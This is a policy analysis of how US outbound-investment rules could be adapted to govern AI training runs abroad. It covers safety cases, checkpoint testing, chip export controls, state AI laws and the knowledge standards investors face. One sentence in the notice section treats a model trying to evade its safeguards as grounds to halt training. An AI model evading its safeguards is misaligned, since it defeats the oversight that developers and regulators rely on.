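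The outbound rule's treatment of subsidiaries would also need to be stricter. Letting a parent with good controls escape liability is sensible when a subsidiary makes its own investments. For a large training run, the parent will often supply the code, the engineers and the money, so it could reasonably be required to make the safety case itself. The "all reasonable steps" standard would fit better where the parent holds a majority of the votes but has little involvement in the subsidiary's technical work.

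### From a ban to a conditional permission

The outbound rule mostly asks investors to classify facts, such as who owns a company and how much compute it used. Once an investor establishes that a deal is prohibited, the deal may not proceed, and the investor does not have to show anything about its effects. A safety case, by contrast, requires the developer to make an argument and a regulator to judge whether it is good enough.

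The national interest exemption is the best starting point for this change, because it already requires an investor to argue for a deal and wait for permission. An adapted rule would keep the prohibition in force until an official signed a decision accepting the safety case. A developer that started training before then would violate the rule even if its model later proved harmless.

However, the exemption lets the U.S. Department of the Treasury excuse an investor from a general ban at its discretion, while developers would routinely need an accepted safety case for a large training run. The department set no level of benefit that entitles an investor to approval and no deadline for its own decision. An adapted rule would need a published standard, such as a maximum acceptable probability of a specified catastrophe, and a deadline for the regulator to accept the case, reject it with reasons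 or ask for changes.

Congress would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. An understaffed agency would let weak safety cases through if a missed deadline counted as acceptance, and could halt training without finding a fault if it counted as rejection. Congress could let the regulator extend the deadline once, for a stated technical reason, and keep the ban in place during the extension. This favors safety while limiting how long the developer waits. It would still require reviewers who understand frontier models, and the Treasury did not hire its outbound investment staff for that work.

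In a cheaper version, the developer would commission an assessment from independent reviewers, file it with the safety case and wait a fixed period in which the regulator could object. This version could use the outbound rule's certification, in which a senior executive vouches for a filing under penalty of law. An executive can more easily certify that test results are genuine and complete than that a future model will be safe, so the certification should cover the evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewers.

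### Notice before the run and during it

The outbound rule defines an investment's completion date as the earliest date on which any interest or right passes to the investor, and the notice is due within 30 days after that date. A training run has no equivalent date. The developer commits money and chips before it starts, the model's abilities may change over weeks or months, and the finished model can be copied. Notice of a training run therefore has to come before the run starts.

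The Commerce proposal partly achieves this by having companies report runs planned for the next six months. A report due on April 15 would have listed runs planned up to October 15. But if a company had decided on April 20 to start a run on May 1, the run would first have appeared in the report due on July 15, more than ten weeks after it began. A training rule could close this gap by requiring companies to give notice a set number of days before each covered run starts.

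Once training began, the developer would have to keep the safety case up to date, because the strongest evidence about a model becomes available only during training. Developers periodically save copies of a model, called checkpoints, which they can test for dangerous abilities. A regulator could accept the safety case for the first part of a run and require test results from a checkpoint before the developer continued. The power to attach binding conditions to an exemption under the outbound investment rule is a precedent for this.

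The outbound rule allows 30 days to correct a notice, which would be too slow for a training run that may last only three months. The Commerce proposal gave companies seven days to answer follow-up questions, closer to what a training rule would need. For the most serious discoveries, such as a model trying to evade its safeguards, the developer should have to stop the run and then report the discovery immediately.

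These additions bring the adapted rule much closer to a licensing system than the original is. To stay closer to the outbound rule, a legislature could require only advance notice at first and add the safety case later. The government would learn which companies train abroad and how large their runs are, but the rule would not let it delay a run that looked dangerous.

### Recognizing foreign safety regimes

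An American developer training a model in Britain or France might also face a safety review there. The United States could avoid duplicating that review by adapting the outbound rule's exception for countries with comparable controls. Because the exception applies to particular types of transaction, the regulator could accept a country's notice system for smaller runs but still require an American safety case for the largest.

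The existing exception is too loose in one respect, because the Treasury can base it on measures that a foreign government "may" take, even if that government has not used the power. For a safety duty, the United States should require evidence that the foreign regulator reviewed the run. The developer could file the foreign decision in place of a new safety case. A law that required review only when models went on sale would not qualify, because the review would come after training.

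Recognition would also require governments to share information. The outbound rule lets the Treasury give confidential filings to a partner or allied government when the filings are important to that government's national security analysis. A similar provision would let two regulators examine the same safety case. Developers may object to sharing their training plans more widely, so the governments' agreement would need to limit who could see them.

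The exception could encourage the harmonization that *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends. A country with a recognized review could make its data centers more attractive to American developers by offering them one approval procedure instead of two. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press trading partners for similar investment controls because of concerns about an unlevel playing field and Americans being treated as liabilities. A unilateral duty on training could raise the same concerns if foreign projects began to avoid American partners and executives, so the United States also has a reason to want harmonization.

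Developers might choose whichever recognized country had the most lenient reviewers. The power to withdraw recognition would partly address this, but diplomatic considerations could make it hard to use against an ally. Recognizing particular kinds of runs for a limited period would let the United States reconsider without singling out a country for punishment.

### A 3 × 10^26 run in the United Arab Emirates

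Suppose a Delaware company wholly owns a subsidiary organized in the United Arab Emirates. The subsidiary plans to train a model with two trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens in a leased data center in Abu Dhabi. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the run will take 3 × 10^26 operations. On 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% utilization, it will last about 87 days. No Chinese person or company is involved in the project.

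The current outbound rule requires no notice or permission at any stage. The Delaware company is a US person and the subsidiary is its controlled foreign entity, but neither makes a covered transaction because neither is investing in or creating a covered foreign person. The run's size does not change this, even though it is 30 times the size at which the rule would prohibit an investment in a Chinese developer. The parent only needs to ensure that the facts do not change. For example, if a Shanghai company wanted to join the project through a joint venture, the parent could not enter the venture and would have to take all reasonable steps to keep its subsidiary out.

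The 2024 Commerce proposal might not have covered the run either, even though the run is three times the proposal's threshold, because the company conducting it is a foreign subsidiary. If the parent's own engineers were in charge, Commerce could have argued that the parent was itself planning or conducting the run, but the proposal did not settle the point.

Under an adapted outbound rule, assume that notice is due for runs above 10^25 operations and a safety case for runs above 10^26. Assume also that the United States has not recognized a safety regime in the Emirates. The parent would then have duties at each stage:

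- **Six months before the start.** The parent notifies the regulator of the run's size, location, purpose and data center operator, and includes a safety plan. The subsidiary may sign the lease, but it would be wise to make the lease conditional on approval.
- **Three months before the start.** The parent submits the safety case. It describes the training plan, the security of the data center, the tests it will run and the results that would make it stop.
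- **One month before the start.** The regulator accepts the case, rejects it or asks for changes. Until it accepts the case, the subsidiary may not begin training and the parent must prevent it from doing so.
- **During the run.** The subsidiary tests checkpoints at agreed points, and the parent reports the results. Training stops if a result falls outside the limits in the safety case.
- **After the run.** The parent reports the final compute total and test results, confirms where the model's parameters are stored and keeps its records for ten years.

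The safety case would depend heavily on earlier models. Suppose the company has already trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the planned total, and found that it gave no meaningful help with biological weapons. The company could argue that the new model will also be unable to give such help early in its training. That argument would be harder to extend to the end of the run, because the larger model may have abilities that the smaller one lacked.

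The regulator could accept the safety case only for the first 10^26 operations, which would take the chips about 29 days. The subsidiary would then test a checkpoint. If the model remained within the agreed limits, training could continue to 2 × 10^26 operations, with another test at about day 58. If the model exceeded them, the parent would need to submit a new argument, perhaps based on stronger control measures, before the run could resume. If the rule had kept the 30-day period for correcting notices, the chips could have performed roughly another 10^26 operations before the regulator heard about the problem.

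Delays would be expensive. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million for a 30-day extension. The company could reduce this cost by using the chips for other work that did not need its own safety case. Because of the cost, developers would want firm deadlines and would have a strong motive to submit a well-prepared safety case early.

If the subsidiary were instead planning another run of 3 × 10^25 operations, the parent would file only the notice and safety plan. The subsidiary could start once the waiting period ended, without a decision from the regulator.

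## The case for regulating chips, developers or products instead

The hypothetical run in Abu Dhabi would use 100,000 advanced chips, and the United States already restricts where such chips may go. Critics of the adaptation could argue that the government should build on those restrictions instead of using investment law. Others would regulate the developer or the finished model, restrict only companies that the government names, or add no duties abroad.

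### Controlling the chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips. Chips suit export control because a large training run needs thousands of them and each one remains under US jurisdiction after it is sold. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the controls' worldwide scope when it revised them in November 2026. A license condition can therefore affect a French or Emirati developer that a duty on US persons would not cover.

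Until recently the controls did not cover rented computing power. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was outside its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This gap allowed Alibaba and ByteDance to train their models in Malaysia. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to end the practice.

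BIS issued its own rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) also describes the rule as closing a loophole.

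The rule requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 units, so the threshold equals about 2,400 A100s. At 40% utilization, those chips would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power from a data center below the threshold to train a smaller model, but hardly enough to train a frontier model.

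Morrison Foerster describes two provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers that operate as a unit, and the license requirement also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. A Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by using a Singapore subsidiary either, because the rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS had confirmed in May 2026 that the same principle applies to chip purchases, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

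These restrictions probably slow training. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses its overseas access entirely. This is better evidence for denying chips to a developer than for a safety condition, which would be meant to let training go ahead on certain terms.

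### What a chip license could require of a foreign run

BIS has already written terms of this kind. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. A data center company could apply for trusted status, which would let it receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return it had to accept conditions, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces:

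- Without permission from BIS, the company could not train the most advanced closed models outside a list of allied countries, or rent out computing power for such training to a company based outside them.
- An American company with worldwide status could place no more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States.
- A company with worldwide status had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under that status.
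- Every company had to report twice a year on the chips in each facility.

The United Arab Emirates was not on the list of allied countries, so a trusted company would have needed permission for the run in Abu Dhabi. One condition required trusted companies to follow the Treasury's outbound investment restrictions as if they were US persons, whatever their nationality. The government could therefore have used chip licenses to apply rules for Americans to foreign companies that wanted American technology. The conditions concerned security and location, and no company had to show that its model was safe, but BIS could have added that as another condition.

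A cloud provider could also check on the developer. Under the January 2025 rule, providers at risk of aiding a violation were supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export the trained model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip sales to China only if the buyer screens its remote users. A safety version could require the operator of the data center in Abu Dhabi to confirm that the regulator had accepted a safety case before letting a large run begin.

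The chip rules now in force require much less of American developers. The November 2026 rule introduced licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but generally exempts shipments to US-based companies if the exporter reports them. The reports are monthly, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). An American developer could therefore train a model of any size in Malaysia, and BIS would learn only who had received the chips. BIS restored an older license requirement for a different group of countries, which includes the Emirates. It could attach safety conditions to licenses for new chips going to Abu Dhabi, but a developer might rent chips already there.

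A larger difficulty is that the developer holds most of the evidence for a safety case. A data center operator could check that a regulator had accepted the case, but a law would first have to require the developer to make one.

Chip conditions also depend on trade policy. Companies were due to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025, but days earlier Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the model category on which the training condition depended. A safety duty in a statute would be harder to drop, although the outbound rule also began as an executive measure.

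Supporters of adapting the outbound investment rule have little reason to oppose chip controls. The adapted rule would require the developer to produce a safety case, and a chip license could require the foreign data center operator to keep records of the training run and to refuse any run that lacked approval. The license would be most useful for checking what happened inside the data center, where the adapted rule is weakest.

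### Laws that follow the developer or the model

California, New York and the European Union have regulated advanced AI without targeting chips or investments. Under their laws, where a model is trained matters little or not at all.

| Law | What the law covers | Effect of training abroad | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one | None | In force since January 1, 2026 |
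| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York | Takes a model outside the law only if it has no other link to New York | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market | None | Duties in force since August 2, 2025 |

California's SB 53 covers a person who "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The Delaware company in the Abu Dhabi example would probably be covered because it initiates the training, even though its subsidiary runs the chips. The law's heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*,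 2025).

Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Unlike many product rules, this second requirement covers a model that the company trains abroad and never sells.

New York's RAISE Act is narrower. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and IRMI both report that it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If engineers in San Francisco directed the run in Abu Dhabi and the company used the model only in its California offices, SB 53 would apply but the RAISE Act would not. If the company also sold access to customers in Manhattan, both laws would apply.

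The limit may help the RAISE Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts states' power to burden trade with other states and countries. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* raises this possibility and notes that California's law, SB 53, has no such provision. SB 53 therefore covers foreign training runs better than the RAISE Act does, but it may be more vulnerable in court.

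If the company planned to offer the model in Europe, the EU AI Act could require it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would exceed the Act's compute threshold. That notice can be due before training ends, so the Commission might learn of the run before the US government did.

Supporters of developer and product laws can point out that these laws already exist and companies are complying with them. A company would gain nothing under SB 53 by moving a training run from Texas to Malaysia. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the New York law as closely tracking California's in many respects, so a developer can prepare for both together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's Department of Financial Services will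 have broad authority to write and enforce rules, so the requirements could become more detailed without a new statute.

None of these laws requires a developer to obtain permission before training. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to implement safety and security protocols before training and to be able to shut their models down, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly. The governor vetoed it. Its milder successor, SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish plans and report risks and incidents. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still start a dangerous training run in Abu Dhabi without seeking approval.

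The state laws are also vulnerable to federal action. Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of "a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Cooley found no federal legislation in place at the end of March 2026. If a federal law overrode the state laws without imposing its own duties, it would remove the only US rules discussed here that apply to a developer's training runs abroad for safety reasons.

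Congress could instead pass a national version of SB 1047 that covered American developers wherever they trained. That would achieve most of the adaptation's aims. The outbound rule's tests for control would still be useful in drafting it, because a test based on who "initiated the training" does not specify when a parent company is responsible for a foreign subsidiary or a joint venture.

### Regulating the company as a whole

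The laws in California and New York identify a developer by its models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers, "not particular AI models or their uses", and suggest triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development. A regulator would then examine how the company conducts its research, protects its models and uses them internally.

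Regulating developers has clear advantages for training abroad. A developer that divides its work among five countries still counts as one company, and it cannot easily hide its total spending by splitting a run between subsidiaries. The regulator would not have to decide when a run begins or whether later reinforcement learning belongs to it. It would also know the developer before any run starts, so it could read the plans for training in Abu Dhabi as part of its ordinary supervision.

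The approach would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. In its findings, the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). A duty triggered by a large training run could cover a small company as soon as it planned one, though it would also miss a dangerous model that needed little compute.

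A regulator that only supervises companies could find a developer's general procedures adequate and still have no power to delay a training run ten times larger than any the company had done before. Supervision could be combined with rules for individual runs if the size of the company determines whom the regulator supervises and the size of the run determines when the developer must wait for a decision. The outbound rule is already close to entity-based regulation in how it treats US persons and their subsidiaries, since the parent has the duties whether or not it takes part in a deal.

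### Naming the companies

During the debate over outbound investment, Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, argued for sanctions on listed Chinese companies rather than rules for whole technology sectors. A list is simpler for investors, who only have to look up a name. The government does the investigating, and it can focus on the companies that worry it most without discouraging harmless investments.

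The argument is stronger for training than for investment in one respect. There are many Chinese technology companies, but Commerce estimates that no more than 15 companies exceeded its 2024 reporting thresholds. An agency could plausibly name every developer that needed a safety case, so no company would have to guess whether the duty applied to it. The agency could also give each developer a contact, a deadline and instructions.

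However, lists can miss new companies, such as a subsidiary that a listed company sets up under another name. In September 2025, BIS tried to address this by extending its restrictions to companies that listed firms own. The extension had been in effect for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In exchange, China agreed to suspend its export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025).

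Delays in adding a name to a list would matter more for training runs than for investments. A run may last three months, and the government would have to learn about it, investigate the developer and publish the listing before it ended. A rule that applies automatically above a threshold does not require the government to notice the run in time. The outbound rule already combines automatic criteria with lists, since its prohibitions depend partly on the Entity List. An adapted rule could likewise impose a general duty on large runs and allow individual orders for developers whose smaller runs gave the regulator reason to worry.

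### Adding no duties abroad

Some opponents would reject a duty on foreign training in any form. The chip industry made the competitiveness case against the AI Diffusion Rule in April 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and warned that it "risks undermining U.S. leadership". The association objected that the rule required licenses for a wide range of mainstream computing products, although Commerce had described it as addressing only the starkest risks. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS dropped the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

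Applied to training, the argument is that an American developer in Abu Dhabi would have to prepare a safety case and wait, while a foreign competitor there could start at once. The American company would lose time, and the world would be no safer if the competitor trained an equally dangerous model. A developer might even move its parent company abroad to avoid a strict enough duty, and the United States would then lose the authority it has now.

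A training duty would add compliance costs on top of the delay. The Center for Data Innovation warns that legal definitions of a frontier model may diverge further and make AI governance more complex. It recommends that Congress have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. A training duty that introduced yet another definition would add to the complexity. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that risks such as loss of control over AI are real, but considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate them. A developer could lose months to reviewers who could not tell a good safety case from a bad one.

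The chip industry's objection applies only partly to an adapted outbound rule. The AI Diffusion Rule affected buyers of chips in most of the world, whereas a duty on training above 10^26 operations would affect a few developers, most of which already have staff working on safety. The problem of the foreign competitor is more serious, but how serious depends on how close that competitor is. A three-month review would take away little of an American company's lead over a competitor that is years behind, but could take away most of its lead over one that is a few months behind. That is a reason to keep reviews short and to seek similar rules in other countries. It is a weaker reason to exempt American developers only when they train abroad, because a domestic duty would put them at the same disadvantage and they could avoid it by moving their training abroad.

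Voluntary commitments are the usual alternative to a legal duty. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026), the companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

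A promise of this kind has advantages for training abroad. A company can apply it to all its work, in any country, without a dispute over jurisdiction. The companies promised to hire auditors about three months after signing, while the Treasury took almost 17 months to turn the order behind the outbound rule into a regulation in force. All six companies are American, so the accord binds many of the developers that a duty on US persons would cover.

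The accord binds its signatories only loosely. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories called it "morally binding" and left room for federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so it is too early to judge how demanding the audits will be. A company that found the audits too demanding could withdraw, and it would be most tempted to do so before an expensive training run that its auditors had criticized.

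Congress could give such commitments legal force through a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules bind its members under a government agency's supervision. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in 2026 that the executive branch was considering one for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and they could appeal its decisions to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Specialists from the industry could review safety cases faster than a new government office could, although critics expect the organization to end up serving the industry's interests. The organization could require safety cases for members' training runs in Abu Dhabi as easily as in Texas, if Congress specified which foreign subsidiaries its rules covered.

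## What a US person would have to know about a foreign training run

People can obey a duty on foreign training only if they can tell that a run falls under it. A developer can tell easily, because it plans and pays for the run. An American who owns 10% of a foreign developer, or rents chips to it, may have to guess. Investors already have this problem under the outbound rule, since they must find out what a Chinese company is building before they buy its shares. Bloomberg Law's *Outbound Investment Rule Embraces New National Security Paradigm* calls the investor's knowledge of the Chinese party's role the rule's "linchpin".

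### Three forms of knowledge

The Treasury Department's *§ 850.216* (2024) treats a person as knowing a fact in any of three situations:

- The person actually knows that the fact exists or is substantially certain to occur.
- The person is aware of a high probability that the fact exists or will occur.
- The person has reason to know that the fact exists.

Suppose an American fund is considering investing in a Chinese lab that plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the level at which the rule prohibits investment. The fund has actual knowledge if the lab shows it the approved training plan. It is aware of a high probability of such a run if nobody will confirm the plan but the lab's chip order and budget make sense only for a run of that size. It has reason to know if it never asked and a routine question would have revealed the plan.

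The high-probability test is older than the outbound rule. According to the NYU Compliance & Enforcement blog, it has been part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials, since 1988 and of the export control regulations since 1996. It targets willful blindness, as when a company pays a foreign agent and avoids asking where the money goes. Hughes Hubbard's *Treasury Adopts the High Probability Standard in Final Rule* stresses that this broad idea of knowledge helps decide whether a deal is a covered transaction. Chip suppliers already apply the same test under export controls, so they would not have to learn a new one if a training rule used it.

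The definition does not give a percentage for "high probability". The first two forms of knowledge extend to facts that have yet to occur, but reason to know covers only facts that exist. A person who carelessly failed to foresee a training run might therefore escape liability. A training rule could close this gap by applying the knowledge test to the plan for the run, which exists before the run begins.

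### The reasonable and diligent inquiry

The Treasury judges investors on the information they had or could have obtained through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry" by the time of the deal. The regulation lists seven considerations, and the Treasury may add others. The right-hand column below lists what each might mean for a training run.

| What the Treasury considers | Equivalent for a foreign training run |
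|---|---|
| Questions the investor asked | Questions about the planned chips, dates, parameters and training data |
| Contractual assurances the investor obtained or tried to obtain | A warranty that the run will stay below a stated compute total |
| Efforts to obtain and consider non-public information | A request for the training plan or the data center contract |
| Public information, and whether it fits what else the investor knows | Announcements of chip purchases, data centers or models |
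| Deliberate avoidance of relevant information | Asking the developer to leave compute figures out of its reports |
| Warning signs, such as evasive answers | Refusal to say how long the developer has reserved the chips |
| Use of public and commercial databases | Databases of AI models and data centers |

No single factor is decisive, because the Treasury looks at all the relevant circumstances together. An investor who makes a reasonable inquiry and still does not learn the crucial fact has not made a covered transaction. If an investor makes no such inquiry, the Treasury may conclude that the investor had reason to know it.

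The U.S. Department of the Treasury generally expects investors to compare a company's answers with both free and commercial sources, as they would when checking for sanctions or corruption, but it notes that the regulation does not require them to review "all" public information. Investors do not ordinarily have to investigate people outside the deal, although they may need to trace the company's owners to find out whether it counts as Chinese.

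### What commenters asked for

Many public comments on the 2024 draft were about how hard it is to get these facts. Commenters told the Treasury that venture capital deals often close too quickly for investors to read everything public about a company, much of which is not in English. The most important information might also be available only to the company itself, and one commenter said that regulatory changes in China were making that information harder to get.

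Several commenters wanted a safe harbor, a guarantee that the U.S. Department of the Treasury would not penalize an investor who had taken specified steps. Others wanted protection for investors who relied in good faith on false answers. The Treasury refused to provide a safe harbor or prescribe particular steps because transactions vary too much. It added the paragraph on considering all the circumstances partly to allow for obstacles to research in China. It suggested that investors obtain contractual assurances from the other side when facts are hard to establish and there are no warning signs.

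One commenter proposed that the Treasury consider only information the investor already had. The Treasury replied that this "could incentivize purposeful blindness". Another commenter argued that a company's refusal to give assurances should not count as a warning sign by itself. The final regulation still lists it as a possible warning sign, but the Treasury will weigh it with everything else.

The Treasury made some smaller concessions. It removed references to the investor's lawyers after a commenter objected that the draft would attribute the lawyers' knowledge to their client. It also clarified that the inquiry concerns the investment target and other parties to the deal, such as a joint venture partner. It declined to publish a list of covered foreign persons but kept the power to name one when a senior official finds that doing so is in the national interest. A training regulator could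 use a similar power to announce that a particular foreign run was above a threshold, so that no American involved could plausibly claim not to know.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury has since filled some of the gaps by answering more than 50 frequently asked questions, although its *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) refers readers to the full regulation for any particular transaction. Under the proposed ban that WilmerHale describes, an investor would need to learn only whether a Chinese company develops AI systems. A training rule with compute thresholds would also require a US person to learn how much compute a training run uses, which is harder to find out.

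### Learning the facts after closing

The Treasury Department (2024) gives investors 30 days to report a deal if they learn only after closing that it was covered. Suppose a fund makes a proper inquiry into a Chinese lab, learns of no model trained with more than 5 × 10^22 operations, and buys shares in March. In September, an engineer shows the fund records of a model that the lab finished training in January using 3 × 10^24 operations. The fund would have had to notify Treasury of the purchase if it had known about this model in March, so it now has 30 days to file a notice.

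After a deal closes, investors must report it if they learn facts that would have changed the deal's status had they known them at the time. If a fund invested in a lab in March and the lab first thought of training a larger model in June, the fund would have nothing to report about its March purchase. The 30-day reporting period starts only when investors have actual knowledge of such facts, and a suspicion is not enough. Investors can breach the rule by failing to ask before closing, but a later suspicion doesn't trigger the duty to report, so they have less reason to keep asking.

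That may be acceptable for shares, since the money has already changed hands. It would be a serious weakness in a training rule, because much of the information about a run emerges while the run is under way and people can still act. An adapted rule could require anyone who can still stop payments, withhold chips or vote against the run to report when they have reason to know that the run has passed a threshold. It would also need to treat a decision to extend a run as a new event with its own duties.

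### Who could learn what, and when

The knowledge standard makes little difference for a developer that trains its own model. The developer might honestly misjudge the final compute total if it extends a run that is going well, but it will know about the extension before anyone else does.

A parent company can usually learn nearly as much. It can demand the training plan before it approves the subsidiary's budget, and it can demand progress reports once the run begins. The Treasury Department (2024) judges whether a parent took reasonable steps to control its subsidiary, and a parent that never asked about a training run costing $100 million would struggle to show that it had.

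An American partner in a joint venture can ask for information before signing, when it has the most bargaining power. Once the venture exists, it may depend on its board seats for information. If the foreign partner supplies all the engineers, the American partner may see little beyond the budget.

A training run's budget can still indicate its size. At $2 per chip per hour, the rent assumed for the Abu Dhabi run, 20,000 chips would cost about $86 million for 90 days. At the same rent, 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilization. A minority investor funding a particular run can make this calculation from the funding proposal. A buyer of ordinary shares may learn about the run much later, from annual accounts that combine training with every other use of chips.

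A data center operator learns the largest possible size of the run when the developer reserves the chips, and it can measure their use every day. But it may not know what the chips are computing, and a developer could divide the work between operators. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations split equally between two data centers would look like 6 × 10^25 to each operator, so each would have to ask whether the developer was using chips elsewhere. A company that only sells chips knows how many it delivered and perhaps where, but seldom how long a run lasted. The adapted rule outlined earlier covers starting, funding and controlling a run, so operators and chip sellers would have no duty unless Congress extended it to supplying computing power.

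A licensee, such as an American software company that pays to use a foreign model, usually gets involved after training has ended. If the developer discloses the number of parameters and training tokens, the licensee can calculate the compute without guessing at chips or dates. If not, the licensee can ask for a warranty about the compute. Either way, it learns this too late to delay the run, unless it agreed to buy access before training. A duty on licensees could still make an unreviewed model harder to sell to Americans, but it would then regulate the sale of the model rather than its training.

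### Estimating a run from outside

Suppose a foreign developer seeks American money for a run but will not disclose its training plan. The investor knows that the data center has a 30-megawatt power supply. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, the site can hold about 20,000 chips. The investor assumes a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 40% utilization and a run of 90 days, each with 86,400 seconds:

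20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

With the thresholds assumed for the Abu Dhabi run, 10^25 operations for notice and 10^26 for a safety case, this run would need only notice. Different assumptions about utilization and duration change the estimate as follows:

| Length of run | 30% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
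| 90 days | 4.7 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 120 days | 6.2 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 180 days | 9.3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

The investor can be confident that the run would pass the notice threshold, because even at 30% utilization the chips would perform 10^25 operations in less than three weeks. It is much harder to judge whether the run would pass the threshold for a safety case, because that would take about 116 days at 50% utilization, 145 days at 40% and 193 days at 30%.

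If the investor thought the training run was equally likely to last any length of time between 60 and 180 days, the chance of it passing 10^26 operations would be about 54% at 50% utilization, 29% at 40% and zero at 30%. Lawyers could argue about whether 54% is a "high probability", but 29% hardly is.

The investor might still have reason to know, because asking how long the developer has reserved the chips could largely settle whether the total exceeds the 10^26 threshold. A 90-day reservation keeps the total below the threshold at every utilization in the table, while a 180-day reservation puts it either above the threshold or just short of it. An investor who did not ask would find it hard to defend the inquiry as diligent.

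Other unknowns can matter more than utilization. If the developer uses half the chips for another project, the 90-day estimate falls to 3.1 × 10^25. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so training with 8-bit numbers could raise the estimate to 1.2 × 10^26.

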